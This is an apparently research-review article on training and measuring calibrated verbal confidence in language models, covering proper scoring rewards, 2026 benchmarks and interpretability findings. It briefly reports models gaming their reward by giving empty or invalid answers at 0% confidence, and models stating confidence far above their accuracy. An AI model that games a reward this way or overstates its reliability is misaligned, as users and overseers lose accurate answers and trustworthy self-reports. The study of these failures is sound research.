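reward = 1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] = p² − (q − p)²

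When p = 0.6, stating 60% earns an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% earns 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. As with the Brier score alone, the average reward is highest when q = p.

With this reward, a model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. When its stated confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is correct, the average reward is p². A model could avoid the penalty completely by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0%, but it would earn zero, less than the average reward for any answer with some chance of being right. This incentive depends on the correctness term. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it produced empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

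The logarithmic score is also proper, but adding it to the correctness reward can again make a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence score better than an honest attempt. For a stated confidence q, it adds ln q if the answer is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong, and both are zero or negative. The table shows the average reward when q equals the true chance of being right.

| Chance of being right | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus logarithmic score |
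|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic score, a model earns a higher reward on average for a surely wrong answer at 0% confidence than for an answer that has a 50% chance of being right, stated at 50% confidence. An honest attempt earns at least as much reward only when its chance of being right is about 65% or higher. A larger bonus for correctness would shrink the range in which the surely wrong answer scores better but never remove it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

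Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which a model saw at most five draws from five options and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. With the logarithmic score, the model chose the invalid answer almost every time and its accuracy was zero, compared with 34.4% with the Brier penalty. The risk of this collapse is greatest on tasks where the model rarely has high confidence. It did not happen on a more realistic set of questions, where accuracy with the logarithmic score was 59.5%, slightly below the 62.1% with the Brier penalty.

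### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The realistic questions came from HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 of these questions and also tested it on six question sets it had not been trained on, covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and science.

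| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: AUROC | Unfamiliar sets: accuracy | Unfamiliar sets: calibration error | Unfamiliar sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a second model as judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
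| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After correctness-only training, the model's calibration error equals its share of wrong answers in both tests (37% and 46%). A model that always states 100% confidence would get exactly these scores and an AUROC of 0.50. Consistent with this, nearly all of the trained model's stated confidences are between 90% and 100%. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because about 90% of its answers there were right.

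The new reward cut the error on HotpotQA to 0.03 at almost the same accuracy. It also worked better than training a second model of the same size to judge the first one's answers. Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues instead prompted the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before giving a percentage, its error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34.

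On the unfamiliar sets, 0.21 is much better than 0.46 but still large. The model's confidences could also be inconsistent with each other. When it gave different answers to the same question in different samples, its average confidences in those answers should have summed to at most 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often above 100% on unfamiliar questions.

### Training the confidence after the answer

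A developer can use the logarithmic score safely if the model can't change its answer to suit the score. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) had the model answer first, then treated that answer as fixed and trained only the tokens of the stated confidence. The chance of being right is settled before the model states its confidence, so the model can't raise its reward by choosing a worse answer, only by moving its stated confidence closer to that chance. The reward calculation also kept the confidence just short of 0 and 1, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

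After an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on TriviaQA, its calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. Unlike most of the earlier results, this training improved how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, as well as its average level. In the same comparison, models trained with the two repairs by Leng and colleagues had errors of 0.326 and 0.361, about the same as asking the untrained model for its confidence. For calibration, a reward based on preferences seems to work much less well than one based on whether the answer is right.

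Transfer to other subjects was uneven. The error fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical exam questions but hardly changed on CommonsenseQA (0.282 to 0.293), although AUROC there rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

### When a model almost never states low confidence

The results also depend on the model that training starts from. When Damani and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a newer model, the error on HotpotQA was 0.36 with correctness-only training and 0.23 with their reward. With the older model, their reward had reduced the error much more, to 0.03. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, September 2026) offers a possible explanation based on a model's confidence prior, the spread of confidence it states before reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B and two other recent models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses,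 and they stated high confidence in wrong answers too.

Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs the model produces. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model nearly always states 95%. Stating 30% would reduce the average Brier penalty from about 0.63 to 0.21, but if the model states it once in a thousand attempts, training can rarely reward it. Wang and colleagues prove that the push towards any confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. A model can therefore improve its average calibration by moving between a few high values, without learning to use low ones.

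Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with the reward of Damani and colleagues. The model's calibration error on mathematics fell from 0.344 to 0.145, but its confidence stayed bunched at high values. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of problems than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues write that discrimination did not improve during training, but in their final results AUROC, which measures discrimination, was 0.82 on mathematics, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model.

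Wang and colleagues' remedy is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Their labels resemble those in the 2022 experiment by Lin and colleagues, who gave right and wrong answers in a sub-task the same label. Wang and colleagues instead average the model's success rate over 50 attempts at the question with a score for the answer itself, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model solves a problem in 40% of attempts, a right answer gets the label 70% and a wrong one 20%. They then pick equal numbers of examples for each label, so that the model practises stating low confidence as often as high.

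This first step lowered the calibration error for all five reinforcement learning methods tested. With the Brier reward, the error on mathematics fell further, from 0.145 to 0.086. On general questions outside the training subject, the error fell from 0.312 to 0.182, but AUROC, which measures how well the model's stated percentages separate its correct answers from its mistakes, rose only from 0.69 to 0.71.

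## Tests in 2026: how reliable stated confidence is and what it reports

Most of the models in those training experiments had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger commercial models are often better calibrated, but in 2026 researchers still found them overconfident, mainly on hard questions.

### Hard questions and easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% right. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test and when they judged whether a given answer was true. On science questions and reading comprehension, every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was underconfident.

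Psychologists have long seen this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. The nine-point gap therefore depends on the mix of questions, and the same models could have looked underconfident on an easier test.

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. They tell the model a person's sex and minimum age, and the model guesses the age at death and states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true chance, so the researchers can check each percentage, whereas most tests can only check calibration over groups of answers. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% on average when the true chance was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%.

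| LifeEval, averages | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| True chance | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between stated confidence and true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence with difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

A model that stated the same confidence at every difficulty would score about 1 in the last row. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.996.

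Every reasoning model had a lower calibration error than every chat model. Some of the chat models were older or smaller, which may explain part of the difference. But the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an error of 0.031, compared with 0.124 for DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base model.

LifeEval covers only one kind of uncertainty, though. Nobody can know when a particular person will die, but a model that has memorized the life tables can work out the probability from them. It doesn't have to detect a gap in its own knowledge, as a user would need it to when asking about the Suez Canal.

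### Newer models

In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues found that newer models differ widely in how reliable their stated confidence is. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so models could not learn the answers in training. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts no model could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered each question three times.

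On questions with four options, a model that guesses at random and states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, although it was one of Google's most recent models. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort.

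The human baseline is a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question and can't represent people in general. The volunteer's Brier score of 0.105 was nearly the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but the volunteer's confidence contained much more information about which answers were right. Gemini got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% every time. Its individual percentages improved on that by 0.040. The volunteer got 70.5% right, which gives 0.208 for a constant guess, and improved on it by 0.103.

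The best models were underconfident about the facts they couldn't know. They tended to state 25% confidence but guessed right much more often, so the wrong options were probably easier to rule out than the researchers intended.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested still newer models on 41 questions about financial and insurance documents, with three attempts at each. When the models had only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 90% for every answer. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but it answered 82.9% correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had an average confidence of about 92% and answered 89.4% correctly. The test is small, and its automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, so the exact gaps between confidence and accuracy are uncertain.

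The wording of the request still matters. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) had models judge whether texts were faithful to their sources. One prompt warned the model that it had been overconfident in the past and asked it to argue both sides before deciding. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.038.

### When the model chooses the problems

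Overconfidence was far greater on open research problems. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). The model then stated a probability for each one. The researchers removed 13 that were already solved or incorrectly stated. For the other 87, the average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved nine, or 10.3%.

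| Stated probability | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

Lack of time is unlikely to explain the shortfall. The model chose problems it predicted it would settle in one or two sessions, and the researchers gave it nearly three weeks for the whole list, with several copies working in parallel.

The forecasts were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but not as actual probabilities. The ranking result is also uncertain, because the model solved only nine problems and some of the problems were closely related.

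The gap is so large partly because the model chose the problems by its own estimates. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 100 problems, but it estimates 10% for half of them and 50% for the rest. Its average estimate is correct. If it attempts only the problems it gives at least 50%, it keeps its overestimates and drops its underestimates, so it forecasts 50% but solves 30% on average.

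This kind of selection exposes errors in the estimates, but it would not hurt a calibrated forecaster. Such a forecaster's success rate matches its forecast at every level, so dropping the problems with low forecasts doesn't change the success rate at higher levels. The result of Khaitan and colleagues is therefore real evidence of miscalibration, and users will meet the same problem whenever they let a model decide which tasks are worth attempting.

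### Where the number comes from

When asked how confident it is, a model might make up a percentage or report an assessment it has already made. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Their prompt contained a trivia question, Gemma's earlier answer and a line break, followed by a request to choose one of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Gemma processes text from left to right, so at the line break it has processed its answer but not the request. Any confidence stored there must therefore come from an assessment made before the request.

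The researchers took the average difference between Gemma's activations (the numbers it computes for each token at each layer) for high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Adding this difference at the line break raised Gemma's stated confidence, and subtracting the difference lowered it. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25. At the colon just before Gemma states its confidence, the effect peaked later, at layers 30 to 35, as we would expect if information moves from the line break to the colon. The same change one token after the line break had no effect.

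This left open whether the activations at the line break encoded a level of confidence or just information about the answer. Kumaran and colleagues took the activations at the line break after a low-confidence answer and put them at the line break after a high-confidence one. The question and answer in the prompt stayed the same, but Gemma's stated confidence fell. Swapping activations between two high-confidence answers did not produce this fall.

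They also blocked the connections through which one token draws on earlier ones, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. When they cut the link from the colon back to the line break, the digit changed in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% in a control test. Cutting the colon's direct links to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. Gemma therefore seems to assess its answer as soon as it has processed it, store the result just after the answer and read it out later.

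Most digits stayed the same despite the block, so this is probably not the only route. The main prompt also began with a statement that Gemma would see an answer it had given before, which may have signaled that an assessment was coming.

The stored assessment contains more than the answer's probability. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Despite this extra information, stated confidence was slightly worse at identifying mistakes than the average token probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

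### A separate signal for accuracy

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that a model's activations can contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. They studied models from three families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One linear probe used the activations to predict how often a model would solve a question in 50 attempts. Another predicted the confidence the model stated when asked for a rating without solving the question.

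Each probe picks out a direction in activation space. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for directions at right angles. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between the accuracy direction and the confidence direction was below 0.04 at every layer.

Directions at right angles can still carry related information, so Miao and Ungar also removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. A probe could still predict stated confidence almost as well as before. But the separation is incomplete, because the similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions reached 0.26 when Miao and Ungar defined them by comparing average activations for high and low values.

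They then used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and changed the activations to move the stated confidence towards it. On mathematics problems, Mistral 7B's calibration error fell from 0.351 to 0.033. The model contained the information needed for a good estimate but did not use it when stating its confidence.

The similarity fell to −0.63 when the prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem interferes with rating it. But their prompt asked for the rating first, and they measured the activations before the model wrote anything, so written reasoning can't have caused the reversal.

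These findings are compatible with those of Kumaran and colleagues, because a model can store an assessment and report it later even if that assessment is a poor guide to its accuracy. The tasks also differed, since Gemma rated an answer it could see, while the smaller models rated their chances of being right without answering. Gemma's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent, so the two signals can't be completely unrelated in that model.

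In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. In two models with 3 billion parameters, they replaced wrong answers in the prompt with the right ones and selected cases where this made the model less confident. They traced the difference in confidence to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. When they replaced the output of the top ten components in Llama 3.2 3B with a fixed average, its calibration error on one set of trivia questions fell from 0.570 to 0.018, with a Brier score of 0.161. A gentler change gave a higher calibration error (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146). The stronger change had probably made the model's confidence more uniform and so less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

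### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

If a model has information about its accuracy but doesn't use it, training might teach it to. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from different categories than the training questions. The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards.

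Yax and colleagues then asked what the trained confidence was tracking. For each question, they measured accuracy as the probability the model gave to the right option. They compared this with output consistency, which shows how concentrated the model's answers are on one option. If pᵢ is the probability of option i and there are M options,

output consistency = 1 + (Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln M

Output consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one. If a model gives 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its output consistency is 0.88.

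On questions close to the training data, confidence followed accuracy more closely than output consistency. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on arithmetic, its confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions about new topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model was often very confident when it reliably chose the same wrong option. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency more closely when Yax and colleagues tested them on science or medicine.

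They call tracking consistency "first-person" metacognition because the model uses information about its own current state. They compare tracking accuracy to "third-person" knowledge, which an observer could gain by watching how often the model gets similar questions right. The ability to track consistency appeared early in training and carried over to new subjects, while the ability to track accuracy appeared later and was mostly limited to questions like those in training. A firmly held false belief is hard to detect from the model's own state because it can produce the same signal as a true one.

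The experiment used only multiple-choice questions, which the models answered without written reasoning. The confidence after training came from a probe attached to the network, while the figure of 0.04 came from numbers the models wrote. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to the probe, and a model trained to state its confidence in words might learn something different.

### Calibration without honesty, and honesty without calibration

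A model whose stated confidence tracks the consistency of its outputs may faithfully report a firm false belief, while one whose confidence tracks its success rate on a topic may be well calibrated without reporting any belief about the specific question. Lin and colleagues argued in 2022 that a model calibrated on diverse questions probably draws on its own internal state. The results of Yax and colleagues suggest that it could instead draw on a record of its past success on similar questions. GPT-3's training labels were such a record. On this interpretation, good calibration on questions similar to the training questions is weak evidence of honesty. On less similar questions, a model's confidence may reveal more about what it believes, even though it is less well calibrated.

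Researchers could test this by comparing questions on the same topic, some where the model's answers are stable and some where they vary. If the model's stated confidence reflected only its success rate on the topic, it would be the same for both groups. But the result would still depend on what we count as the model's belief. Gemma's stated confidence followed an assessment that its token probabilities mostly did not explain. If we judged that confidence by how often Gemma repeats an answer, it might look unfaithful even if it matched the assessment.

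A model's decisions also provide evidence about what its stated confidence reports. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded their confidence. They then asked the same questions again and let the models decline to answer. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities, which were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence therefore seems to reflect something that also guides the model's decisions. This is better evidence that the report is sincere than a match between stated confidence and success rate would be.
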